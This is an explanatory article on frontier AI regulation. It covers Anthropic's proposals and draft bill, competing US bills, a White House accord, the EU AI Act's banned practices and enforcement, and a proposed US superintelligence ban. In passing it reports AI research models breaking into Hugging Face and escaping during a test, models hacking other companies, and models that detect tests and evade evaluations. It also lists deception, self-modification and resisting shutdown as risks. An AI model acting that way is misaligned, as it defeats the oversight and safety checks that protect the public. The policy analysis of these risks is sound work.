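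Covered developers would test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. They would publish an overall risk report every six months and tell a government agency about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Within six months of the law's passage, they would engage an independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would read the unredacted reports, use the company's most capable models, question the company about them, and publish a review of its risk assessment.

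The agency could act if a developer skipped a required report or evaluation, chose an unqualified or non-independent evaluator, or gave the evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if the developer or the evaluator found that the models, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use. Anthropic also wants civil penalties for developers that fail to test or report. These penalties would increase with repeated violations and the developer's worldwide revenue.

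Anthropic offers lawmakers several ways to restrain the agency. One is to let it act only on those listed grounds, never on its own assessment of the risk. If the company and the evaluator both missed a danger, officials with intelligence about it could do nothing unless they could show that the evaluation was deficient. The company, the evaluator and the agency would in effect all depend on the same tests, so a flaw in those tests could make all three fail together, which is known as a common-cause failure.

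### The comparison with aviation

Amodei compares advanced AI to cars, aircraft and medicines, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed or operated. Amodei proposes a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Developers would have to put their models through technical tests and audits, and the government would block or reverse the release of any model that failed. Amodei accepts that the most powerful systems may soon be more like weaponisable nuclear material and need stricter rules, but thinks it is too early to write them.

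The aviation analogy supports a stricter law than the one Anthropic proposed. An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified the design, so a slow review keeps the aircraft on the ground. Under Anthropic's framework, a developer that has filed its reports and engaged an evaluator can release its model, and the agency has to find grounds to intervene.

Amodei also warns against writing a fixed list of safety requirements into law. Requirements that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are not on the list. Anthropic had run into this problem with its own Responsible Scaling Policy, and a statute is much harder to amend than a company's policy. The obvious remedy is to let an agency update the rules, but that would give officials more of the discretion that Anthropic wants to limit.

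Anthropic preferred to limit officials' power. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) described its main terms in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to weigh the harm that a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI objected that the draft did not require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

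The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI and prevented state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. These provisions are also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's position in June that Congress should override state laws only with a federal law at least as strong as the company's framework. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

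### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

Testing a model before release does little about a danger that grows inside a company, where each model can help build a stronger one. Amodei (2026) therefore proposed a broader law in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators who work inside the companies. It would also limit how fast AI improves itself and the pace of frontier development generally. Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

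The most specific measure is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build its successor. However fast the research went, new models could then contribute to their successors at most about four times a year with a 90-day wait, or about six with a 60-day wait. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait, which would allow 26 times a year. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

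An inspector can easily check how long a wait lasted. It is harder to confirm that the model went unused, because a company can use it for internal research without any customer noticing, so the rule depends on having evaluators on site. The rule also needs a definition of "much stronger". If the definition is loose, a developer could avoid the wait by taking several smaller steps.

### Three bills in Congress

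Through most of 2026, lawmakers proposed national safety rules for companies in exchange for overriding state laws. A June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have set those state laws aside for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that combined a power to block models with a similar override (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). That month, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and a coalition of other organisations urged the Senate to let states go further than any federal law (ARI, 2026).

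By December, proposed legislation included what the coalition wanted. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three main proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* and find that none would override stronger state laws. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
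|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What stops a model | A government decision that it is dangerous, without binding federal safety standards | The lack of an approval, which a developer needs before release | Failure to meet government standards, or unacceptable danger |
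| Who decides | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Commerce Secretary |

MONITOR is the closest to aviation regulation because it keeps a model off the market until the government approves it. FRONTIER is the loosest. The version Obernolte introduced in July relied on audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that grew with the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised version.

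The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Evaluators would test a model both before the developer's own staff use it and before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could require companies to set and follow limits on how fast capabilities grow, and could require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, which would add a narrow prohibition to a law that otherwise relies on layered safeguards.

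A company could probably challenge a decision in court under any of the bills. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies work, allows this for final decisions unless Congress provides otherwise. Judges usually ask whether the agency acted lawfully and gave adequate reasons. That test is much easier for the government to meet than the one in Anthropic's October draft, under which the court would have decided everything afresh. The SAFE AI Act would provide "due process", along with civil penalties and emergency powers against models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

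The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face looks like such a case, and when Jacobs presented the bill, she mentioned models that hack other companies. Liability applies even when every test has missed the danger, so it gives developers a reason to search for dangers more thoroughly than the rules require. Liability deters less as the possible harm grows, because a company cannot pay more than it owns.

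The draft's main weakness is that most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If the President signed the bill in July 2027, those measures would start in January 2029. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that another year or two of progress at the current rate would probably produce what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

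### The voluntary accord

The White House has moved faster by asking for promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI). Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. According to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), the administration's Super Intelligence Force oversees this work and is under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton.

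On these dates, the auditors would be in place about two years before most of the SAFE AI Act could take effect. They could be useful even without a veto, since a company may find it awkward to ignore its own auditor. But the deadline is only a promise, so a company that missed it would not be breaking the law. The companies will also have hired their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due.

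Informal pressure may still make the accord hard to refuse, especially for a company that wants federal contracts. But officials can apply such pressure without published criteria, and the company has no decision to appeal. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR's licences would in effect formalise the administration's existing approach. If so, the bill would give companies some legal protection as well as a new burden.

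### How a block would work

Suppose Congress passes the SAFE AI Act as drafted and the 18 months have gone by. A developer finishes a new model, and the government evaluators in its offices test it. They find that the model can guide someone with little training through most of the steps for making a dangerous virus, which the government's standards do not allow. Because these tests come before internal use, the developer should not yet have used the model for its own research.

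In most cases, the developer would probably fix the model by retraining it and adding filters, then submit it again after a delay of weeks or months. It might also dispute the result, for example by arguing that a student could find the same instructions in a library. If the evaluators still thought the model too dangerous, the Commerce Secretary could block its release, and the developer could challenge that decision in court.

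If the developer released the model anyway, it would face civil penalties and probably an emergency order to halt the release. The order would work if the model ran only on the developer's servers, but not if the developer had published the weights, because people around the world would have copies that no American official could recall. Even after a successful block, the weights remain on the developer's computers, so the government still depends on the developer to protect them from theft.

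The same failed test would have different consequences under other rules. Under MONITOR, no one would need to issue an order, because the developer would lack an approval. Under Anthropic's October draft, the department would have to build its own case for a court, and the model could presumably go on sale unless the judge agreed. If the model failed during the SAFE AI Act's first 18 months, the government would have only its emergency powers, which a serious but not immediate danger might not justify.

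### Capture and political misuse

Many critics see proposals like Amodei's as regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used that phrase to describe the November plan. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

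An industry can gain from strict rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow, or from weak ones that leave established companies alone. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, sees both dangers in a rival plan that OpenAI published in June. Mandatory audits and tests could impose costs on any start-up that reaches the frontier. OpenAI also wants CAISI to develop its methods with the companies it measures, and an agency that keeps revising its standards can always be influenced by whoever knows most about the technology.

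High revenue thresholds answer the worry about start-ups fairly well. The danger of weak rules is more serious, and Anthropic's October draft is the best evidence for it. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that self-certified auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. In June, Anthropic had suggested better arrangements, including paying evaluators from a common fund and randomly assigning the best ones to companies. Government evaluators would remove the commercial pressure altogether, though officials who spend years in a company's offices may come to share its views.

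A regulator can also serve the politicians who appoint it. The Commerce Secretary, whom the President appoints, could block a model to punish a company over a dispute unrelated to safety. Hashim reads Anthropic's draft as the work of a company that a "capricious executive branch" had already targeted. To guard against such retaliation, Anthropic proposes limiting the grounds for action, requiring equal treatment of equally capable models, and sending disputes to court.

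Each of those protections also slows the government's response to a real danger. The best compromise is a temporary emergency order that would take effect at once and lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Anthropic proposed this in June, but Hashim's account of the October draft does not mention it. A company whose model was wrongly blocked would then lose some weeks of sales, while a wrongful release might be impossible to undo.

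### What the tests may miss

A power to block dangerous models is of little use without people who can identify them. Anthropic admits that a mature field of independent evaluators does not yet exist. However, Khan counts only roughly five frontier developers, so reviewing a report from each every six months would mean about ten reviews a year, plus testing new models. Khan suggests that at this scale government assessors could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing.

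The rule for unfinished tests matters as much as the number of assessors. OpenAI's plan would require CAISI to evaluate models before release, but CAISI could not block them, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. If ten models came up for review in a year and the assessors finished six on time, the other four could go on sale without a completed test under OpenAI's plan but would have to wait under MONITOR. A staff shortage would therefore make OpenAI's plan less safe. Only under MONITOR would it cost companies money and so give them a reason to ask Congress for more assessors.

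More staff would not solve the scientific problem. Khan points out that nobody has an agreed method for measuring loss of control or AI's ability to improve itself, and a dangerous model that can tell a test from real use might pass anyway. Supporters of embedded evaluators reply that the evaluators would also see evidence besides test scores, such as the company's incident logs and how the model behaves at work. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, calls independent monitors inside the companies one of the most promising suggestions. Limits on the growth of capabilities would also help, because they would slow a dangerous model even if it had passed its tests.

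Some models are dangerous before anyone plans to release them. A licence for release would not have covered the research model behind the Hugging Face break-in. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before internal use, as the coalition had asked in September, but the models escaped in July during a test. Rules on how to contain a model during testing would have been more useful, and Hashim credits Anthropic's draft with provisions on containment failures. An outside evaluator might also have pressed OpenAI to act on its own staff's findings in May.

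## The EU AI Act: banned uses within a layered law

The European Union can already block a dangerous AI model, while Congress is still debating whether officials should have that power. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to inspect the most capable models, restrict access to them and fine their developers, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. These powers come from the AI Act, a 2024 law that bans a few uses of AI and requires safeguards for many more. The law applies to any company that sells an AI system or model in the EU, wherever it is based.

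### The tiers of the Act

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (Pingen, 2025) lists them as unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The Act bans unacceptable practices and leaves minimal-risk software, such as spam filters, almost unregulated.

A system can count as high-risk if it is part of a product that already needs outside safety certification, such as a medical device, or if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. That list includes sorting job applications, marking exams, deciding on welfare benefits and assessing asylum claims. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must manage its risks, train it on suitable data, keep records, allow for human oversight and make it accurate and secure. Under Article 9, the provider must first design out risks as far as technically possible, then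 control those that remain, and finally inform and train the people who will use the system.

These layers share a weak point. A provider can decide that its Annex III system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, and the high-risk duties then no longer apply. The provider must document that decision and register the system, and it cannot exempt a system that profiles people. For most Annex III uses, the provider also certifies its own compliance. One mistaken or self-serving judgement at the start can therefore remove all the later safeguards at once, much like a common-cause failure.

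The Act requires transparency for limited-risk systems. A chatbot's provider must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake in the course of their work must label it. Companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect.

A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their providers must document them and publish a summary of the training data, though the rules are lighter for open-source models. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also test it (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10²⁵ operations, the same figure Anthropic later proposed for the United States. A provider can argue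 that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models below the threshold, so training compute is only a first filter.

### The ten banned practices

Article 5 originally banned eight practices. In July 2026 the EU added two more through the digital omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act. The list below follows the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

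| Point | Banned practice | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques | Only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely |
| (b) | Exploiting someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour | Only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely |
| (ba) | Generating intimate or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent | Providers of general image tools can avoid the ban through adequate safeguards |
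| (bb) | Generating child sexual abuse material | The same, plus some defences in national law |
| (c) | Social scoring | Only if the resulting treatment is disproportionate or concerns an unrelated part of life |
| (d) | Predicting that a person will commit a crime, solely from a profile or personality traits | Tools that support a human assessment already based on facts |
| (e) | Building facial recognition databases by scraping images from the internet or CCTV | Only untargeted scraping |
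| (f) | Inferring people's emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses |
| (g) | Using biometric data to infer race, political opinions, union membership, religion or sexuality | Labelling of lawfully acquired data, and some police uses |
| (h) | Live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public | Three purposes, with authorisation |

Most of the bans cover selling a system as well as using it. Point (h) covers only use, and only by law enforcement. A company may therefore sell live facial recognition to a police force that is not allowed to use it. A supermarket that scans its customers' faces has to justify the practice under data protection law instead.

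The Act does not cover people who use AI for purely personal purposes. Someone who makes a fake nude image of a classmate may break other laws, but under the AI Act the app's provider is responsible.

### Predicting crime from a profile

A regulator who accuses someone of breaking the crime prediction ban has to show that:

- they sold an AI system, put it into service for this purpose, or used it;
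- the system assessed individual people;
- it assessed or predicted their risk of committing a criminal offence; and
- it did so solely by profiling them or assessing their personality.

Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their behaviour, finances or movements. The regulator does not have to show that the prediction hurt anyone, whereas the manipulation ban requires actual or likely harm.

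The exception covers systems that support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, provided that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. No one has to authorise the exception in advance, so the police decide whether it applies, and a regulator or court can disagree later.

The Act bans a police force from scoring every resident by age, nationality, address and debts, then visiting those with the highest scores to warn them against burglary. But if a witness and a stolen phone connect a man to a burglary, a detective may use software to check whether his known movements fit the time and place, because the suspicion came from evidence. The ban also doesn't normally cover forecasts of which streets will have the most burglaries, since these assess places rather than people.

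The word "solely" is difficult because the force in the first example might add one trivial fact to each score, such as an old complaint from a neighbour, and argue that the scores no longer rely solely on profiling. The Commission anticipated this argument in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which require any additional elements to be real and substantial.

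A tool that escapes the ban in this way is still on Annex III's high-risk list if police use it to assess someone's risk of offending. The Act was therefore originally designed to apply safeguards to such a tool, but the omnibus has postponed the duties for Annex III systems until December 2027. Until then, a police force with enough real evidence to escape the ban will face few of the Act's other safeguards, although data protection and criminal procedure law still apply.

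### Live facial recognition by police

The ban in point (h) applies to systems that identify people by comparing their faces, or other biometric features such as gait, with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. It covers only live identification for law enforcement in places open to the public, including privately owned ones such as shopping centres. "Live" means without significant delay, so police cannot avoid the ban by holding the images for a minute.

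Police may use such a system only where it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- searching for missing people or particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack; or
- finding a suspect in one of the serious crimes listed in Annex II, if the maximum sentence in that country is at least four years.

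Even then, the member state must first pass a law allowing it. The police must assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database, and get permission for each use from a judge or an independent authority whose decisions are binding. In an emergency they can start without permission but must request it within 24 hours. If permission is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. They must also report every use to two national regulators, and no decision with an adverse legal effect on a person may be based solely on the system's output.

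Suppose police have good reason to think that a man wanted for armed robbery will pass through a railway station one afternoon. If the country's law permits it and a judge agrees, they may scan the station for his face then. If he were wanted for pickpocketing, they could not do this even with a judge's approval, because ordinary theft is not on the Act's list of qualifying crimes. They also could not check every passenger against a database of everyone with a criminal record, because the system may only confirm the identity of specifically targeted people.

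The rule against relying on the output alone matters because most alerts may be wrong. Suppose 100,000 people pass through the station and the software wrongly matches one face in 10,000 (both illustrative numbers). It would produce about ten false alerts and identify at most one real suspect.

The exception to this prohibition is itself a set of layered safeguards. They are not fully independent, because the judge and the impact assessment both rely largely on information from the police, so a misleading account of the threat could get past both. The reports to regulators give some protection afterwards, but the police must leave sensitive operational details out of them.

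If detectives search a recording of the same station the next day, the identification is no longer live, so the ban does not apply. The search is instead classed as high-risk and will often need authorisation, but that requirement also starts in December 2027.

### The exclusion of national security

Article 2(3) excludes AI from the Act if it is sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies to any type of organisation, including a private contractor working for an intelligence agency. Neither the Article 5 bans nor the Act's safeguards apply to excluded AI.

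Police break the Act if they use live facial recognition on cameras at a demonstration to find a protester who broke a window. But an intelligence service can use the same cameras to scan the crowd for foreign agents, and the Act doesn't require it to get a judge's approval, register the system or report its use. The Act may therefore not cover a government's most intrusive surveillance.

One clause excludes both domestic surveillance and war from the Act. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, calls this a "double blind spot" in *Enforcement spotlight* (2026). The Centre says France, supported by Italy and Sweden, led the effort to widen the national security part of the exclusion during the negotiations. Legislators left military AI to international humanitarian law and national rules, which the Centre considers out of date.

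The Centre also points to Gotham, a data analysis platform from the American company Palantir. Its users include Europol, the EU border agency Frontex, French intelligence and several German state police forces, and the Centre writes that the Act does not apply when these agencies invoke national security. That probably overstates the exclusion. Because of the word "exclusively", a police force that uses one system for both terrorism and burglary should still have to follow the Act in its burglary investigations. In a 2020 case about telephone and internet records, the EU's Court of Justice held that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. It is unsettled how far that reasoning limits the AI Act's explicit exclusion.

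The Act therefore still protects people from the ordinary police, welfare offices, tax authorities, schools and immigration services. But people depend on national constitutions, human rights courts and national oversight bodies for protection from intelligence services and armies. These safeguards can be effective. Støyva (2026), in *Tilsyn stengte KI-system hos dansk politis e-tjeneste*, reports that an oversight body shut down an AI system at PET, Denmark's security and intelligence service, after security problems came to light. However, the safeguards vary in strength between countries, a difference that a common EU law would normally reduce.

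### Who enforces the Act

National market surveillance authorities, the kind of regulator that also removes unsafe products from shops, enforce most of the Act. Each country decides how to divide the work. Denmark passed the first implementing law in May 2025, according to PPC Land's *Denmark sets precedent with early AI Act implementation legislation*. Denmark named three authorities: the Agency for Digital Government, the data protection authority and the court administration.

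Denmark was the first country to implement the Act. Its Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen) explains in *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis* how Danish authorities divide enforcement of the bans. The agency enforces the original bans on manipulation, exploitation, social scoring, face scraping and emotion recognition, while the data protection authority handles crime prediction and biometric categorisation. This division leaves out the ban on live facial recognition because Denmark has a long-standing opt-out from EU rules on police cooperation. The opt-out also exempts Danish police from the crime prediction ban.

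The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models throughout the EU. The omnibus also made it solely responsible for AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. If ChatGPT manipulated its users, the case would go to the AI Office, because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and the model. If a Danish telemarketing company built a manipulative sales tool on OpenAI's model, Danish regulators would handle the case. National authorities keep some cases even when the same provider made both the system and the model, including cases about systems provided by police forces and banks.

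This arrangement reduces the chance that 27 regulators will treat the same chatbot differently, but it makes enforcement depend on a single office. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to investigate, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. According to the text of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) published by the Future of Life Institute, the Office can inspect premises, act on complaints and recover its costs from companies that break the rules.

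Individuals and organisations can complain to a regulator or enforce the new bans directly in court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

| Rules | Maximum fine | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Original eight bans | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | In force from 2 February 2025; full enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
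| Two added bans | €35 million or 7% | From 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | €15 million or 3% | Duties from 2 August 2025; Commission's powers from 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency | €15 million or 3% | From 2 August 2026; older systems have until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
| High-risk systems | €15 million or 3% | From December 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2028 for products |

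The maximum fine for a banned practice is normally €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher figure once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures.

A police force has no turnover, and each member state decides whether and how much to fine its own public bodies. Where a state has chosen not to fine them, enforcing the bans on police conduct depends on regulators' orders and on lawsuits, but someone scanned in a crowd may never find out that they have a reason to sue.

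### The record by late 2026

For the first 18 months, the bans were law but regulators lacked most of the Act's powers to enforce them. In a report on whether to amend the list of bans, the European Commission acknowledged that it had little experience to go on. Many member states also missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities.

The first results came from Denmark. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had finished its first inspections for banned practices, in telemarketing and other industries. No regulator appears to have announced a fine under Article 5 by early December 2026. This could mean that companies gave up the banned practices, that few had used them, or that regulators had not looked very hard for violations. Banned uses inside a workplace or police station can continue for a long time before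 a regulator hears of them.

The rules on general-purpose models have faced a more public test. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes the Commission's response to safety incidents at AI companies. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), by November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details: how many incidents had occurred, whether they affected the EU, what the companies had changed since, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

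The Act may not cover all of the Hugging Face break-in. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the break-in. The Commission has stronger grounds for asking how the companies protect the models they sell.

In an open letter, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow these questions with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. They also wanted the EU to check companies' claims about matters such as training compute, because the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations. This would take staff, and Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 people, or about seven for each of the five frontier developers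 that Khan counts. The omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office without giving a number.

### A ban that depends on safeguards

The two bans added by the omnibus grew out of a scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which had produced sexualised images of real people. The Commission opened an investigation in January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms, because the images had spread on X. But Article 5 did not forbid the tool that made them. The Commission's draft of the omnibus had no such ban. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the member states' governments and the Parliament added it.

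Under the new rules, a company that designs an app to undress people in photographs breaks the law whatever safeguards it adds. A company that provides a general image generator breaks the law only if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images without major technical changes, and the company lacks adequate safeguards to prevent this reliably and correct any misuse it learns of. A generator with good filters could therefore be legal while a similar one without them is prohibited.

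Whether this prohibition applies to a system depends on the quality of its layered safeguards. The useful product stays legal, and neglecting safeguards still carries the Act's heaviest fines. But a regulator can no longer identify a breach from what the system can do, and must judge how well the filters work. If one request in 10,000 gets past them, a popular generator could still produce many illegal images a day, and nobody yet knows whether a court would call that "reliable" prevention.

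A small foreign app developer could also ignore the ban and the fine, so on the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services. If app stores and search engines remove these apps, the ban can work even against a company that no European regulator can find.

### Too narrow or too vague

The Grok episode supports the complaint that Article 5 is too narrow. A list of banned practices covers only the harms that legislators thought of, and the EU took about a year to close this gap. Critics can also point to the national security exclusion and the word "solely" in the crime prediction ban. The Commission's guidelines address part of this criticism by discouraging token evidence and explaining how the bans fit with other laws. A practice missing from Article 5 may still break data protection, consumer or platform law.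 But only the legislature can add a ban or remove an exclusion.

Companies can complain that some of the bans are too vague. To break the manipulation ban, a system must "materially" distort behaviour by "appreciably" impairing someone's ability to decide, and cause or be likely to cause "significant" harm. Suppose a shopping assistant falsely tells a customer that only two rooms are left at a hotel. That is deceptive and may change what the customer does, but losing €40 on a room is probably not significant harm. If the same trick sold a loan that ruined the borrower, the harm probably would be significant. Between those cases, a company has to guess, and a wrong guess can lead to a fine of up to 7% of its turnover.

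The guidelines help by distinguishing manipulation from what the Commission calls "lawful persuasion", which is transparent and respects people's autonomy, as Privacy World's *The European Commission’s Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains. They also give practical examples, but they are not binding. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur (the Federal Network Agency) notes in *Prohibited practices* that each case needs its own assessment. Guidance can also arrive late. The Commission published only draft guidance on the two new bans on the day they took effect, and comments remain open until 8 January 2027.

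The two complaints mostly concern different bans. The rule on live facial recognition is precise, with defined terms and a list of crimes, but critics say it permits too much. The manipulation ban can cover techniques that nobody has invented yet, but only because its wording is open. Court rulings could make that wording more predictable over time without a change in the law, while the exclusions will remain until governments agree to give them up.

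## The American bill to ban superintelligence

Unlike the EU's bans, which leave the technology itself legal, a broad ban would outlaw it. The best-known call for a broad ban is the Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which it describes as AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until most scientists agreed that developers would build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it.

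More than 800 prominent people signed, including the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Prince Harry. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, signed alongside Susan Rice, who advised Barack Obama.

The proposal is a sweeping ban that would end if its two conditions were met. But the Statement doesn't specify what share of scientists makes a consensus, or who would measure public support. A law would have to define both, although a petition doesn't need to. Otherwise, if three quarters of researchers thought a design was safe, both sides could claim to be right about whether there was a consensus.

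### What the bill forbids

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. Unlike the Statement's prohibition, the bill's ban would be permanent, so lifting it would take a new law.

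The bill bans any system that meets either of its two definitions of superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) gives the first as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The second covers any system that could plan humanity's destruction or disempowerment and then bring it about. The sponsors' earlier definition, in Sanders and Casar's 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, was wider. It covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

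The bill also outlaws systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six such characteristics, and Del Schlangen explains in the November issue of the magazine Reason that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another is the capacity to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

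These rules go much further than requiring a licence to release a model. Merely possessing the research model behind the Hugging Face break-in would probably be an offence. An investor who paid for a forbidden training run would also break the law, as would anyone who downloaded a stolen copy of the resulting model.

Finally, the bill would pause work on "advanced" AI, which Stan says means systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before public release.

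The department would be a cabinet-level agency with a board of expert advisers. Its staff would monitor advanced systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown. They would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

A person who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to their summary, companies could also face the "corporate death penalty", or forced dissolution. Reason reports that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. If testers warned an executive that a planned training run would probably produce a model able to automate AI research, and the executive approved it anyway, a prosecutor would not have to prove that the executive wanted that result.

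### What would happen if a developer refused

If a company quietly continued a large training run the day after the bill became law, the department responsible for catching it would have no staff yet. Detection would depend on employees who reported the run and on ordinary federal investigators. A large American developer would probably still obey, because hundreds of people would know about a violation and the executives would risk prison. A small group that needs less computing power, or a company that moves its work abroad, would be much harder to stop.

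The pause could also last far longer than the sponsors intend. If a President who disliked the new department left its posts empty, or the Senate refused to confirm its leaders, the pause would continue indefinitely, even though nobody had found the paused systems dangerous.

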